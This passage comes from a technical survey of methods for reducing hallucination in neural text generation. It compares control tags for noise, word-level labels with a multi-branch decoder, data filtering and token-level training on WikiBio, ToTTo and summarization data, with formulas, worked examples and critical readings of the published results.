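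Planning is easier to carry over to a pretrained model, because a plan can be ordinary text, as the macro plans nearly were. In the 2022 paper, Puduppully and colleagues mention a system from 2020 that first chose the content of each sentence and then used a pretrained language model to write it. They left a pretrained version of their own model to future work. It is hard to infer from the older results how much a plan would add to a pretrained model, because the networks without plans that the planning models beat were small and had learned English from a few thousand game reports.

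Training can also encourage copying without adding a copying component to the network. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) deals with language models that answer questions from a supplied passage but sometimes ignore it and rely on what they learned in training. In a collection of such answers, those that copied more from the passage tended to contain fewer unsupported statements. The paper's method uses three kinds of prompt to obtain answers that copy heavily, then applies preference tuning, which trains a model to give a preferred text more probability than a dispreferred one. The resulting model, CopyPasteLLM, was trained on only 365 examples. On FaithEval, which tests whether answers stick to the passage, its accuracy was 12.2% to 24.5% better than that of the best competing method.

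This is good evidence that a large model can learn to copy without the formula that earlier models used to choose whether to copy at each word. The tests used passages of prose, though, where a copied fragment usually includes its subject. In a box score, the number 30 is alone in its cell, so the model still has to determine which player or team it belongs to.

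## How does telling a model how noisy each training example is reduce hallucination?

Copying, planning and confident decoding all add parts to the network. Controlled generation does not change the network, but adds a label to its input to describe a property the output should have. During training, a program derives the label from the reference text, so the label always matches the text. After training, the user chooses the label.

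Length is the simplest property to label, because a program can count it. Suppose every WikiBio table in the training data begins with a tag for "short" or "long", depending on the length of its reference. The network learns to match sentence length to the tag, so a user can get a short sentence by putting the "short" tag before a new table. Special tokens used this way are called control tags. *Controlling Output Length in Neural Encoder-Decoders* (2016) describes a finer version, in which the decoder receives a learned vector for the remaining length at every step. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) traces the use of control tags in language models to CTRL, a 2019 model whose developers put a code, such as the source domain, before each pretraining document.

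*Controlled Hallucinations* (Filippova, 2020) uses the tag to indicate noise, meaning how much of a reference its table does not support. The method gives every training pair a noise score between 0 and 1, sorts the scores into five classes of equal size, puts the tag for the class in front of each table, and trains the network as usual. When the network describes a new table, the input begins with the tag for the cleanest class.

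This helps because an ordinary network learns an average over careful and careless references. If c is the noise class, the average is

P(y | x) = Σ P(c | x) × P(y | x, c)

where the sum runs over the five classes. Suppose that, among tables without a nationality, 5% of the references in the cleanest class give one anyway and 55% of those in the noisiest, with an average of 30% over all five. An untagged network learns a probability of about 30%. A tagged network can learn the separate figures, and the tag for the cleanest class then selects the 5%. The noisy references still teach it grammar and the usual shape of a biography.

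### Two ways to score noise

Counting words gives the length of a reference, but its noise has to be estimated. Filippova's simpler estimate is word overlap:

hal_WO(x, y) = 1 − |W_y ∩ W_x| / |W_y|

W_y is the set of distinct words in the reference, and W_x is the set in the table. The reference for Kian Emadi has 11 distinct words, not counting punctuation. Three of them ("kian", "emadi" and "track") are in the table, so the score is 1 − 3/11 ≈ 0.73.

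That is too harsh, because "born", "is" and "a" are harmless and "cyclist" restates "cycling". Only "29", "july", "1992" and "british" add information, which gives 4/11, or about 0.36. Rebuffel and colleagues illustrate the method with a score of 80% for this reference, and admit in a footnote that readers may find it too high. Sorting the scores into classes removes some of the problem, since nearly every biography contains "is" and "a". It does not help with paraphrase, so a reference that states a supported fact in new words may still be put in a noisy class.

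Filippova's other score can be used even when the input and output share no words. It compares two networks of the same design, trained on the same references. Both assign a probability to each token in a reference. The conditional model receives the table and the reference's preceding tokens, while the language model receives only the preceding tokens.

If the table lists a birth month, the conditional model should put most of its probability on that month, while the language model has to spread its probability over all twelve. The conditional model therefore does better on supported tokens. On unsupported ones it can do worse, because it expects something related to the table. The score is the share of tokens that meet both of these conditions:

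- the conditional model's most probable token is not the actual one;
- P(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁) > P(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁, x), so the language model finds the actual token likelier.

In Filippova's example, a table lists someone's profession as writer but gives no nationality, and the reference reads "first-name last-name is a french writer". After "is a", the conditional model predicts "writer", while the language model gives a small probability to many continuations, including nationalities. Suppose the language model gives "french" a probability of 0.02 and the conditional model gives it 0.005. The word "french" counts as noise because the conditional model predicted a different word and gave "french" a lower probability than the language model did. The conditional model then correctly predicts "writer", so that token does not count as noise. If the other four tokens are also fine, the score is 1/6 ≈ 0.17.

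The language-model score penalizes inferred facts less than word overlap does. One reference describes Ozren Nedoklan as "a yugoslav footballer and manager", although his table has no occupation field and does not contain the word "yugoslav". Word overlap gives the sentence a high noise score, but the language-model score is zero. Filippova's explanation is that both jobs can be inferred from the club names and the years as manager in the table.

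This tolerance also lets some unsupported text count as clean, because the conditional model is the ordinary network trained on the same noisy references and has learned their predictable additions. For example, if it correctly predicts a nationality from a name, that nationality is scored as clean even though the input doesn't support it.

### What the tag did on WikiBio

Filippova tested both scores with a small recurrent encoder-decoder, without pretraining. The tagged versions differed from the plain one only by the single token at the start of the input. Filippova compared these models with confident decoding and with the structure-aware network that had the best published BLEU score on WikiBio. Raters judged the output for 200 test tables, with three ratings per sentence. They could accept facts that followed from background knowledge, and often chose "mostly faithful" for inferences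 such as calling someone French because the table gives Paris as the birthplace.

| Model | BLEU | PARENT precision | PARENT recall | Faithful (%) | Faithful or mostly faithful (%) | Table cells covered | Fluent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain encoder-decoder | 41.0 | 75.9 | 42.0 | 51 | 67 | 4.5 | 90 |
| Same, cleanest 20% of data only | 31.9 | 76.3 | 37.7 | – | – | – | – |
| Same, word-overlap tag | 36.5 | 79.5 | 40.9 | 76 | 82 | 4.3 | 93 |
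| Same, language-model tag | 36.1 | 78.5 | 40.3 | 66 | 80 | 4.5 | 96 |
| Confident decoding | 38.1 | 79.5 | 40.6 | 68 | 92 | 4.1 | 95 |
| Structure-aware network | 45.4 | 74.0 | 44.0 | 41 | 55 | 4.7 | 89 |

The share of fully faithful sentences rose from 51% with the plain network to 76% with the word-overlap tag and to 66% with the language-model tag. Both improvements were statistically significant, and the sentences also became more fluent.

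Whether the tags beat confident decoding depends on how one treats the middle grade. The word-overlap tag produced more sentences that were fully faithful, but raters judged 18% of its output plainly unfaithful, compared with 8% for confident decoding. Confident decoding was safer for someone who accepts reasonable inferences but wants to avoid invented facts, although it covered fewer facts and requires far more changes to the network.

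Filippova tried discarding the noisy examples, which is simpler than labelling them, and trained only on the cleanest 20%, the roughly 117,000 pairs with the lowest word-overlap scores. Precision rose by only 0.4 points, while recall fell by 4.3 and BLEU by 9.1, so Filippova did not send this version to the raters. The network with the word-overlap tag, which learned from both the clean and the noisy pairs, had precision 3.2 points higher than the network trained on the clean pairs alone.

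### Coverage and length

Filippova concludes that a tag can reduce hallucination without reducing coverage. The ratings support this for the language-model tag, whose sentences expressed 4.5 table cells on average, the same as the plain network's. The word-overlap tag improved faithfulness more, but its coverage was slightly lower, at 4.3. However, PARENT recall fell for both tags, by 1.1 points with word overlap and 1.7 with the language-model score. Rebuffel and colleagues report a larger gap, with a recall of 40.5 for the word-overlap tag against 45.0 for their own standard network. These results suggest that the language-model tag lowered coverage little, if at all, and that the word-overlap tag probably lowered it somewhat.

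The tag may also just teach the network to be brief. A short reference has less room for additions, so the examples tagged as cleanest could mostly be the shortest ones. Filippova accepts that this may be true of the word-overlap tag but thinks the language-model score selects different examples. Outputs averaged 17.2 tokens with confident decoding, 17.8 with the word-overlap tag and 18.7 with the language-model tag. All three methods covered about 0.24 table cells per token, so their differences in coverage are almost entirely differences in length.

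Faithfulness is less closely related to length. Confident decoding produced the shortest sentences, but fewer of them were fully faithful than with the word-overlap tag. If "mostly faithful" sentences are also counted, the rankings by length and faithfulness match, with the shortest output the most faithful. Three systems are too few to settle this, and Filippova gives no average length for the plain network. The experiment also lacked the natural control, a network with a length tag set to produce sentences of the same length.

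Work on summarization provides better evidence. In *Multilingual Summarization with Factual Consistency Evaluation*, Aharoni, Narayan and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned mT5-XXL, a large pretrained encoder-decoder, on BBC articles and summaries in 45 languages. An NLI model labelled each training summary as entailed by its article or not, and the label became a tag. For both the tagged model and an untagged one, they selected one version by ROUGE, which measures overlap with the reference summaries, and another by NLI score. Among the versions chosen by ROUGE, the tagged model's summaries were longer (1.00 times the reference length, against 0.93), but raters found more of them fully supported by the article (49% against 44%). Among the versions chosen by NLI score, the tagged model's summaries were shorter, and the two models tied at 47%. The tag therefore helped in only one of the two comparisons,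 and shorter summaries cannot explain that gain.

Zhang, Yavuz and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Abstractive Summarization via Entity Coverage Control*, tagged each training example by the share of the summary's named entities that also occur in the source, using three classes of equal size. A model could score well by naming very few entities, so they checked for this and found that theirs named almost exactly as many as the untagged model. On XSum, a dataset of news summaries, 51.3% of the entities were in the source with the tag for the lowest class, 53.5% with the middle one and 59.4% with the highest, so the tag does control this share, though fairly weakly.

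Annotators also read 50 of these summaries. With the tag for the highest class, the share containing extrinsic hallucinations fell from 54% to 41%, while the share with intrinsic ones fell only from 39% to 37%. This is what one would expect if the tag separates out references that add information that is not in the source, but does not teach the model to represent its source more accurately.

### When filtering works better

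Both summarization studies also compared tags with filtering, and Filippova's result does not hold in them. *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* (2022) compared the two on hospital notes, using its own implementation of Filippova's word-overlap tag. The table below shows the main faithfulness result from each experiment. For the 45-language data, it uses the more faithful saved version of each model.

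| Data | Measure | All data, no tag | Tag | Filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiBio | PARENT precision | 75.9 | 79.5 | 76.3 |
| XSum | Entities found in the source (%) | 54.1 | 59.4 | 70.5 |
| News in 45 languages | Summaries judged fully supported (%) | 47 | 49 | 52 |
| Hospital notes | Hallucinated entities (%, lower is better) | 36.8 | 36.5 | 18.4 |

One likely reason is pretraining. Filippova's network had to learn English from the WikiBio references, so losing 80% of them hurt it badly. The other three experiments started with models that could already write and needed examples mainly to learn the task. In the 45-language experiment, the model did better even though filtering left only about 41% of the examples for an average language.

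Aharoni and colleagues found that training on less of the noisy data accounted for part of the gain. When they chose checkpoints by ROUGE, the NLI score was 64.4 with all the data, 69.6 with a random subset the same size as the filtered one, and 72.2 with either filtering or the tag. Filtering scored higher than the tag only when they chose checkpoints by NLI score, at 76.5 against 71.4. They also point out that labelling mistakes may hurt tagging more than filtering, since tagging keeps every noisy example.

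Filtering still had drawbacks. On XSum, it lowered ROUGE more than the tag did. On the hospital notes, it slightly reduced the share of supported facts that the summaries included, and a clinician who rated ten cases found the filtered model's prose less fluent.

A tag can also fail almost completely, as it did on the hospital notes. A summary there averages about 23 sentences, and 59% of all reference sentences contain something the notes don't adequately support. A tag can only steer the model toward the cleanest kind of text in the training data, and very few of these summaries can be clean throughout. WikiBio is easier. Even on the strict count by Dhingra and colleagues, 38% of its references add nothing beyond the input, so a class made up of the best 20% could be clean. Rewriting the unsupported sentences before training worked best on the hospital data, reducing the hallucination rate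 to between 3.8% and 5.6%.

### Several tags at once

A single noise score cannot distinguish between kinds of noise, and it describes a whole text when only a few words may be wrong. In *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features*, Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues (2021) used several tags to separate the kinds. Their data are conversations in which only one speaker has passages from Wikipedia. Of the informed speakers' 73,571 training replies, 44% use the first person, and an NLI model classified only 23% as following from the passage, so strict filtering would have removed most of the data.

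Each training reply received three tags. The first recorded whether it contained words such as "I" or "my", the second whether the share of its words found in the passage was in the low, middle or high third, and the third whether the NLI model classified it as entailed by the passage. When generating a reply, the system always sets the tags to no first person, high overlap and entailment. Rashkin and colleagues also tried resampling, in which the system generates up to ten replies and stops when one passes all three tests. Resampling can be used with a model that cannot be retrained.

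They fine-tuned two pretrained models, GPT-2 and T5. The table shows T5's results on topics that occurred in training. Three people rated each of 100 replies per version on scales from 1 to 5.

| T5 version | Entailed by the passage (%) | Faithfulness | Objectivity | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 45.1 | 3.66 | 2.82 | 4.84 |
| Tags | 89.0 | 4.64 | 4.53 | 4.66 |
| Resampling | 74.7 | 4.14 | 3.82 | 4.77 |
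| Tags and resampling | 94.0 | 4.42 | 4.30 | 4.82 |

The entailment scores overstate the controlled versions' improvement, because the same NLI model was used to produce their tags and select among their samples. Human ratings still confirm that they improved. However, adding resampling to the tags raised entailment but lowered the human faithfulness rating from 4.64 to 4.42, so a higher entailment score does not always mean more faithful output.

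The tags have overlapping effects. In development tests, the tag discouraging first-person wording alone raised entailment from 44.4% to 65.1%, the entailment tag alone raised it to 80.0%, and all three tags together raised it to 89.4%.

The tagged model's replies were somewhat less relevant. In one conversation, a speaker says that even riding a bike is hard without a sense of balance. The untagged GPT-2 gives a sympathetic reply, while the tagged one replies that unicycles "have also been used in activities similar to mountain biking or trials". The tags also didn't prevent reasoning errors. When asked whether George Foreman invented the grill that carries his name, and given a passage crediting Michael Boehm, the tagged model took most of its words from the passage but still answered incorrectly: "yes, he did it by michael boehm of batavia, illinois".

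### Tags in large language models

In *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2025), the tags label examples that the researchers made unfaithful on purpose. The task is to write a paragraph answering a question from supplied documents. Certain attention heads (the separate sets of attention weights in a transformer) mainly fetch information from the input. Switching off 100 of these heads made the model produce errors much like its usual ones. The researchers collected the resulting answers, then fine-tuned Llama 2 models with one tag before faithful answers and another before unfaithful ones.

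For the model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuning on faithful answers alone gave an average of 73.0% supported statements. Adding the unfaithful answers and the tags raised this to 80.0%. The tags also allowed a further step at decoding time, in which the model scores each possible next token under both tags and combines the scores as

1.2 × (score under the faithful tag) − 0.2 × (score under the unfaithful tag)

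This favours tokens that the faithful tag makes more likely and brought the figure to 82.4%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the three figures were 74.4%, 80.4% and 83.8%. Human annotators found 87.5% of the larger model's final answers fully supported, compared with 76.8% after ordinary fine-tuning, and rated them more complete (3.8 against 3.2 out of 5). However, an automatic measure of completeness on one of the five datasets, the share of expected claims that the answers contained, fell from about 48% to between 42% and 43% at both model sizes.

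The tagged model also had extra training examples, so the tag may not account for all of the improvement from 73.0% to 80.0%. The result does show that a large model can learn from unfaithful text without imitating it if the text is labeled. The quality of the unfaithful answers also mattered. Those made by swapping names or relations helped only slightly, probably because models seldom make such crude mistakes.

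*Introspective X Training* (2026) tags training data for general quality at every stage of training a language model, using either five labels, as in Filippova's scheme, or written critiques. With critiques, a user can describe the desired output in ordinary language instead of choosing from a fixed set of labels. In principle, the user could ask for faithfulness to a table, but the model would need training critiques that mention unsupported facts.

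Labels can also make a model worse at handling short prompts. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) trained models on artificial languages, with and without information about each text placed before it. The models trained with this information were worse at inferring a text's hidden properties from short prompts, but they caught up when prompts were longer and did better on downstream tasks. A data-to-text input may be only a few facts long, so anyone adding labels during pretraining would need to test the model on inputs that short.

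## Does control word by word work better than control sentence by sentence?

A sentence-level tag applies to every word of a reference, whether or not the table supports that word. Under a tag for noisy text, the network therefore learns to write Kian Emadi's supported name and sport along with his unsupported birth date and nationality. Rebuffel and colleagues (preprint 2021, journal 2022) argue that one score cannot describe a reference that is only partly supported. They label each word and redesign the decoder so that it learns from supported and unsupported words separately.

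Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata had already labelled individual words in 2018, but they added the labels up into one reward for the whole sentence, so the reward did not show which words were at fault.

### Labelling each word

A program produces the labels. It scores only the words that carry information, which are nouns, names, adjectives and numbers. In the Emadi sentence these are "kian", "emadi", "29", "july", "1992", "british", "track" and "cyclist". The program compares each of them with every row of the table. A word that occurs in the row scores 1. For any other word, the score depends on how often the word and the row occur together across the dataset:

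score = ((co − m) / (M − m))²

Here co is the number of times the word and the row occur together, and M is the highest such count for any word with that row. The constant m is 5, and a word with a count of 5 or less scores 0. A word's final score is its highest score over all the rows.

Suppose the row "role: rider" occurs with "cyclist" 805 times, with "british" 205 times and with its most frequent word 1,005 times. After subtracting 5 from each count, "cyclist" scores (800/1,000)² = 0.64 and "british" scores (200/1,000)² = 0.04. Word overlap, the simpler of the two noise scores behind the sentence tag, counts both words as noise because neither is in the table. Co-occurrence scores can reflect that "cyclist" restates the table's content in other words.

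The program then averages the scores within each statement, a stretch of text that expresses a single idea. It finds the statements with a dependency parser, which links each word to the word it depends on grammatically. Some links, such as the one between a noun and its adjective, mark the start of a new statement. If "track cyclist" is one statement, its average is (1 + 0.64) / 2 = 0.82. If "british" is another, its average is 0.04. Words in statements that average above 0.4 count as supported, and the rest as unsupported. Averaging gives every word in a phrase the same label, so the program does not label "29" and "1992" unsupported but the "july" between them supported.

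To test the labels, Rebuffel and colleagues had people mark the unsupported words in 300 WikiBio sentences, each from a different table. The program agreed with them on 87.5% of the words, but a program that flagged nothing would have agreed on about 77%, because the reported scores imply that people marked only about 23% of the words. The program found 59.8% of the words that people marked, and people had marked 80.6% of the words it flagged. For the same threshold, the paper's appendix reports 74.6% of the marked words found and 67.0% of the flags correct, and does not explain the difference.

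The program wrongly flagged "excluding asia" in the reference for the banker Alex Wilmot-Sitwell, whose table describes him as president for "europe and emerging markets (ex-asia)", probably because it did not match "asia" with "ex-asia". The program can also miss errors, because its formula gives a score of 1 to any word in the table, whatever role the word has in the sentence. If a reference gave someone's birthplace as the place of death, the place name would still score 1.

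Even so, the labels are much better than the earlier ones by Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata, which matched people's annotations on 46.9% of the words in the same test. People had marked only 21.3% of the words flagged by those earlier labels. For the golfer Ryan Moore, almost the whole reference was flagged, including the statement that he plays on the PGA Tour, even though that is in his table.

Rebuffel and colleagues also trained their new decoder on each set of labels. The new labels raised PARENT recall from 39.28 to 45.01 and BLEU from 32.15 to 40.51, but PARENT precision only from 76.91 to 77.71. So the older labels' false alarms mainly reduced coverage, because a decoder that learns to treat supported facts as hallucinations will tend to leave them out.

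### Three branches in one decoder

The new network has one encoder and three parallel decoders, called branches. The content branch should learn to express what is in the table, the hallucination branch to produce unsupported words, and the fluency branch to keep the sentence grammatical. Each branch is a recurrent network with its own state, and all three receive the previous word and the same attended content from the table. At every step the network mixes their states:

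d = w_c × d_c + w_h × d_h + w_f × d_f

The d terms on the right are the states of the content, hallucination and fluency branches, and the w terms are their weights, which add up to 1. The network then uses the mixed state d to generate the next word as usual, either from the vocabulary or by copying.

During training, the label of the word that comes next sets the weights. The paper's example is the reference "Giuseppe Mariani was an Italian art director", whose table does not support "Italian":

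| Words to predict | Label | Content weight | Hallucination weight | Fluency weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giuseppe Mariani was an | Supported | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Italian | Unsupported | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| art director | Supported | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The network predicts the first four words from the content and fluency branches. It switches the content branch off and the hallucination branch on at "Italian". The content branch has no weight in this prediction, so an error on "Italian" does not directly change that branch, and the hallucination branch learns the word instead. The weights switch back at "art". All three branches receive "Italian" as the previous word, so the content branch still learns how the sentence continues after it. The fluency branch stays on throughout because grammar does not depend on whether a statement is supported. Rebuffel and colleagues found in early experiments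 that switching branches fully on and off worked better than other ways of setting the weights.

When the trained network describes a new table, there are no labels because the words have not been generated yet. The user sets the weights by hand, and they stay the same for the whole text. The recommended weights are 0.4 for content, 0.1 for hallucination and 0.5 for fluency. So although the method is word-level in training, the user controls the whole output with one setting, much as with a sentence tag.

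A simpler way to use the same labels is to delete the flagged words from the references and train an ordinary network on what remains. This would turn the Mariani reference into "Giuseppe Mariani was an art director", which is a good sentence. But many deletions leave sentences incomplete, and the network learns to write incomplete sentences. For the gymnast Polina Miller, the network trained on filtered text wrote only that she "is a", while the multi-branch network wrote that she "is a russian gymnast" and gave her birthplace.

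### Results on WikiBio

Rebuffel and colleagues compared the multi-branch network with five others. The standard network is an encoder-decoder with attention and copying. The hierarchical network has attention that follows the structure of the table and is trained on three additional tasks. The network with unlabelled branches also has several decoder branches, but its training does not assign them to content or hallucination.

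| Text | BLEU | PARENT precision | PARENT recall | Words flagged (%) | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | – | – | – | 23.82 | 19.2 |
| Standard network | 41.77 | 79.75 | 45.02 | 4.20 | 13.8 |
| Same, filtered references | 34.66 | 80.90 | 42.48 | 0.74 | 12.0 |
| Unlabelled branches | 35.17 | 71.72 | 39.84 | 7.98 | 14.8 |
| Hierarchical network | 45.14 | 75.09 | 46.02 | 10.10 | 16.8 |
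| Sentence tag (word overlap) | 36.50 | 79.50 | 40.50 | – | – |
| Multi-branch network | 41.56 | 79.00 | 46.40 | 1.43 | 14.6 |

The share of flagged words, which the paper calls the hallucination rate, fell from 4.20% with the standard network to 1.43% with the multi-branch one. Its sentences were slightly longer and its PARENT recall was higher, so the improvement did not come from writing less.

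However, the program that counts the flagged words also labelled the training data. A network trained to avoid the words this program flags will do well on its count, but may still produce the kinds of hallucination the program misses. The results for filtered text suggest that this happens. The filtered network's sentences averaged 12 words, and 0.74% of its words were flagged. That is about 0.09 flagged words per sentence, so at most about 9% of its sentences could contain one. Yet human annotators found 13.9% of its sentences less than fully factual.

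PARENT, which does not use the labels, shows no gain in precision over the standard network (79.00 against 79.75). A real gain might not show up in PARENT, because a network that stops guessing nationalities also loses the credit PARENT gives for correct guesses. But the evidence from automatic metrics for fewer hallucinations still depends on the labels.

Human ratings are therefore more important here. Sixteen annotators rated the reference and the output of three networks for 300 tables. In the table below, only sentences with no unsupported content count as factual, while the fluency figures include "mostly fluent" sentences.

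| Text | Fluent or mostly fluent (%) | Fully factual (%) | Table cells covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 98.7 | 32.0 | 4.47 |
| Standard network, filtered references | 93.5 | 86.1 | 4.07 |
| Hierarchical network | 97.4 | 55.0 | 4.45 |
| Multi-branch network | 99.6 | 76.6 | 4.46 |

The multi-branch network covered as much of the table as the hierarchical one and was factual far more often. Filtering made the output even more factual, at 86.1%, but the sentences were less fluent and covered about 0.4 fewer cells on average. For the Indonesian entertainer Zack Lee, whose table lists three occupations, the filtered network's output described him as an actor, and the multi-branch network's as an actor, boxer and model. Someone who needs to avoid false statements above all might still prefer the filtered network.

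The multi-branch network could also be more specific without inventing anything. The table for Christy Mihos lists him as a member of the Massachusetts Turnpike Commission. The standard network described him as a member of the state's House of Representatives, and the hierarchical network described him as a state representative from 1999 to 2004, his years on the commission. The multi-branch network correctly called him a former member of the commission. But it still sometimes added unsupported nationalities, as when it described the historian Wayne Dynes as "american", although his table gives only his name, birth date and occupations.

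#### What the comparison leaves out

The annotators did not rate the standard network or the sentence tag on WikiBio, so there are no human ratings to show how much the branches improved on either. In Filippova's own study, raters found 76% of the sentences from the word-overlap tag fully faithful, almost the same as the 76.6% for the multi-branch network. The sentences covered 4.3 table cells with the tag and 4.46 with the branches. The studies used different raters, tables and instructions, so these figures cannot be used to rank the methods, but they give no reason to think the branches are more faithful.

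The automatic comparison with the tag is also doubtful. Rebuffel and colleagues report training their own version of the tagged network, but its BLEU, PARENT precision and F-score are identical to those Filippova published, and its recall is only 0.4 points lower. The row also has no figures for flagged words or length, which are easy to calculate from a network's output. The scores may therefore come from Filippova's network, which was much smaller, with a state of 128 numbers instead of 600.

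If so, the difference in size could explain much of the tag's low recall. The multi-branch network scored 5.9 points higher than the tag, but Rebuffel and colleagues' standard network also scored 3.0 points higher than Filippova's untagged one. About half of the gap may therefore be unrelated to how either method controls hallucination.

It is also unclear how much the branches contribute. The network with unlabelled branches did badly, with 7.98% of its words flagged, and Rebuffel and colleagues conclude that several branches do not reduce hallucination unless labels guide them. This is probably right, but that network differs from theirs in other ways, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the labels. They also did not test labels without branches. An ordinary decoder could be trained on the complete reference, with the flagged words left out when calculating the training error.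 It would still process whole sentences, as the branches do, but would not need two extra decoders, which make the network larger and slower to train.

### Moving the weights

Once the network is trained, a user can change the balance between the branches without retraining it. The table shows some of the settings that Rebuffel and colleagues tried on WikiBio.

| Content | Hallucination | Fluency | BLEU | PARENT precision | PARENT recall |
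|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 38.90 | 80.37 | 44.96 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 41.56 | 79.00 | 46.40 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 42.68 | 72.99 | 45.81 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 22.64 | 53.92 | 32.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2.03 | 57.88 | 4.82 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 85.01 | 1.02 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 15.51 | 56.93 | 32.85 |

In the first three settings, the weight of the hallucination branch acts like a control for hallucination. As it increases, BLEU rises and precision falls, as one would expect if the network guesses more of the extra content in the references. A weight of 0.1 lowers precision by 1.4 points and raises recall by the same amount. The paper uses this weight because it gives the best F-score, 56.16.

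With the hallucination branch off, the multi-branch network's F-score is 55.29, almost the same as the standard network's 55.28. The multi-branch network has a small lead on this measure only when the hallucination branch contributes a little. Rebuffel and colleagues suggest that the branch gives the network more freedom in its wording. This is plausible because the input supports some of the words labelled as hallucinations, and the hallucination branch has learned those too.

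Control stops working once the hallucination branch has a weight of 0.3, and at 0.5 the network produces almost no usable text. Precision at 0.5 is 85.01, the highest in the table, but recall is only 1.02. The hallucination branch fails because it wasn't trained to produce whole sentences. During training it contributed only to unsupported words, while the content branch handled the rest. Giving most of the weight to the fluency branch restores some of the text, since that branch helped predict every word.

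The sentence tag does not have this problem. Each of its five classes contains complete references, so the network has learned to write whole sentences under every tag. Filippova shows the output for one table under three tags, and unsupported content increases with the tag's noise level. A tag is the more dependable control for a user who wants to adjust how much the text may add, even though it is cruder in training.

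### Training on noisy ToTTo

The only human evaluation that directly compares the branches with a sentence tag uses ToTTo. Rebuffel and colleagues trained on the original Wikipedia sentences instead of the annotators' revisions, and gave the networks only the highlighted cells, about 3.6 per table. An original sentence may depend on the surrounding article or have little to do with the cells. In one example, the input gives an electronic component's output voltage range, "1.25 – 37", but the sentence describes the component's internal circuits.

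| Text | PARENT precision | Fluent (%) | Fluent or mostly fluent (%) | Fully factual (%) | Fully or mostly factual (%) | Cells covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reference | – | 97.1 | 97.1 | 79.4 | 91.2 | 3.62 |
| Standard network | 56.6 | 26.5 | 55.9 | 20.6 | 53.0 | 2.82 |
| Same, filtered references | 56.7 | 8.8 | 29.4 | 50.0 | 70.6 | 2.71 |
| Sentence tag | 77.6 | 38.2 | 61.7 | 32.4 | 61.8 | 2.73 |
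| Multi-branch network | 50.4 | 50.0 | 91.2 | 55.9 | 85.3 | 3.61 |

The multi-branch network did best on every measure in the human evaluation. Of its texts, 55.9% were fully factual, compared with 32.4% for the tag, and it covered nearly one more cell per text. Filtering came close on factual accuracy, but fewer than one in ten of the filtered network's texts were fully fluent.

PARENT precision gives almost the reverse ranking, with the tagged network far ahead and the multi-branch network last. From a table about the first episode of the television series *Huge*, the tagged network produced "June 28, 2010: Huge million viewers." This output scores well because nearly every word is in the table, but it is not a sentence. The multi-branch network wrote that the first episode "was watched by 2.53 million". It did worse on the voltage range, which it gave as "approximately 1.25".

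These human ratings probably come from a small sample. Every percentage in them matches a whole number out of 34 after rounding, which suggests that each system had about 34 rated texts. If so, 55.9% is 19 texts, the tag's 32.4% is 11 and the filtered network's 50.0% is 17. The difference between 19 and 17 is too small to separate the systems, and even the difference between 19 and 11 could be partly luck. The difference in fluency is more convincing, since 31 texts were at least mostly fluent, against 21 for the tag. The raters also judged 79.4% of the original references fully factual, compared with 32.0% on WikiBio. That is oddly high for data that the paper describes as extremely noisy, so the raters may have been more lenient here.

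The tag may have been at a disadvantage as well. Rebuffel and colleagues attribute its poor sentences to the small number of training examples with a hallucination ratio of 0. In Filippova's scheme, the cleanest class always contains a fifth of the examples, which would be about 24,000 for ToTTo. Rebuffel and colleagues seem to have used the ratio itself, which left the network with few examples to learn from at the setting they chose. A tag with five equal-sized classes might have produced better sentences, although its cleanest class would still have contained some noise.

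### Other data and larger models

Both datasets consist mostly of names, dates and short phrases. Rebuffel and colleagues warn that their labels may not work on tables full of numbers, such as the basketball scores in RotoWire, and they did not test them there. Any player can score 30 points, so how often "30" co-occurs with a player's name is almost no evidence that he scored 30 in a particular game. If another player did, the number is in the table and counts as supported. The labels would therefore miss most of the errors that copying leaves behind in sports reports, where a correct figure is given to the wrong team.

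All the experiments used recurrent networks trained from scratch, though the design allows other kinds of decoder, including transformers. Roberti's doctoral thesis, *Deep Learning Methods for Faithful Data-To-Text Generation*, includes the same experiments and explains that a transformer's decoder generates text more slowly and that adding branches would slow it further. Roberti also rules out networks that write one character at a time, because the labels have to match the units the network writes.

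More recent work keeps the word-level labels but drops the branches. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *BALTO*, make the same argument about large language models. They trained models with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses and training makes each one more or less likely according to its score. In a pilot test on financial questions, only 2.77% of the tokens in an average response were hallucinated, so a low score for the whole response mostly penalizes correct words.

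Their method has another language model check each factual claim against the source and locate the words at fault. If a response says that revenue "declined by 11.4%" and only the figure is wrong, the method penalizes only the figure. Each hallucinated token gets −1, and the supported factual tokens split an equal positive total. With 2 hallucinated and 40 supported tokens, each supported token gets 2/40 = 0.05, and the sum is zero. This balance is meant to stop the model from learning to write less or to pad its responses with safe facts. On three benchmarks and two sizes of Qwen3, the method produced the most faithful output in all six combinations, beating the best alternative by an average of 3.1 points. Because a language model checks the claims, the method can also handle numbers, for which co-occurrence is unreliable.

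That comparison included other token-level methods, so the 3.1 points do not measure the advantage of token-level over response-level training. Huang, Carvalho and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring that advantage in *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift*. They took summaries with deliberately inserted errors, such as "October" for "November", and trained models to classify each token as correct or corrupted. Training changed only the classifier and an adapter (a small set of added weights). They then removed the classifier and generated text with the adapter in place. For comparison, they trained the same models to assign a single label to the whole summary.

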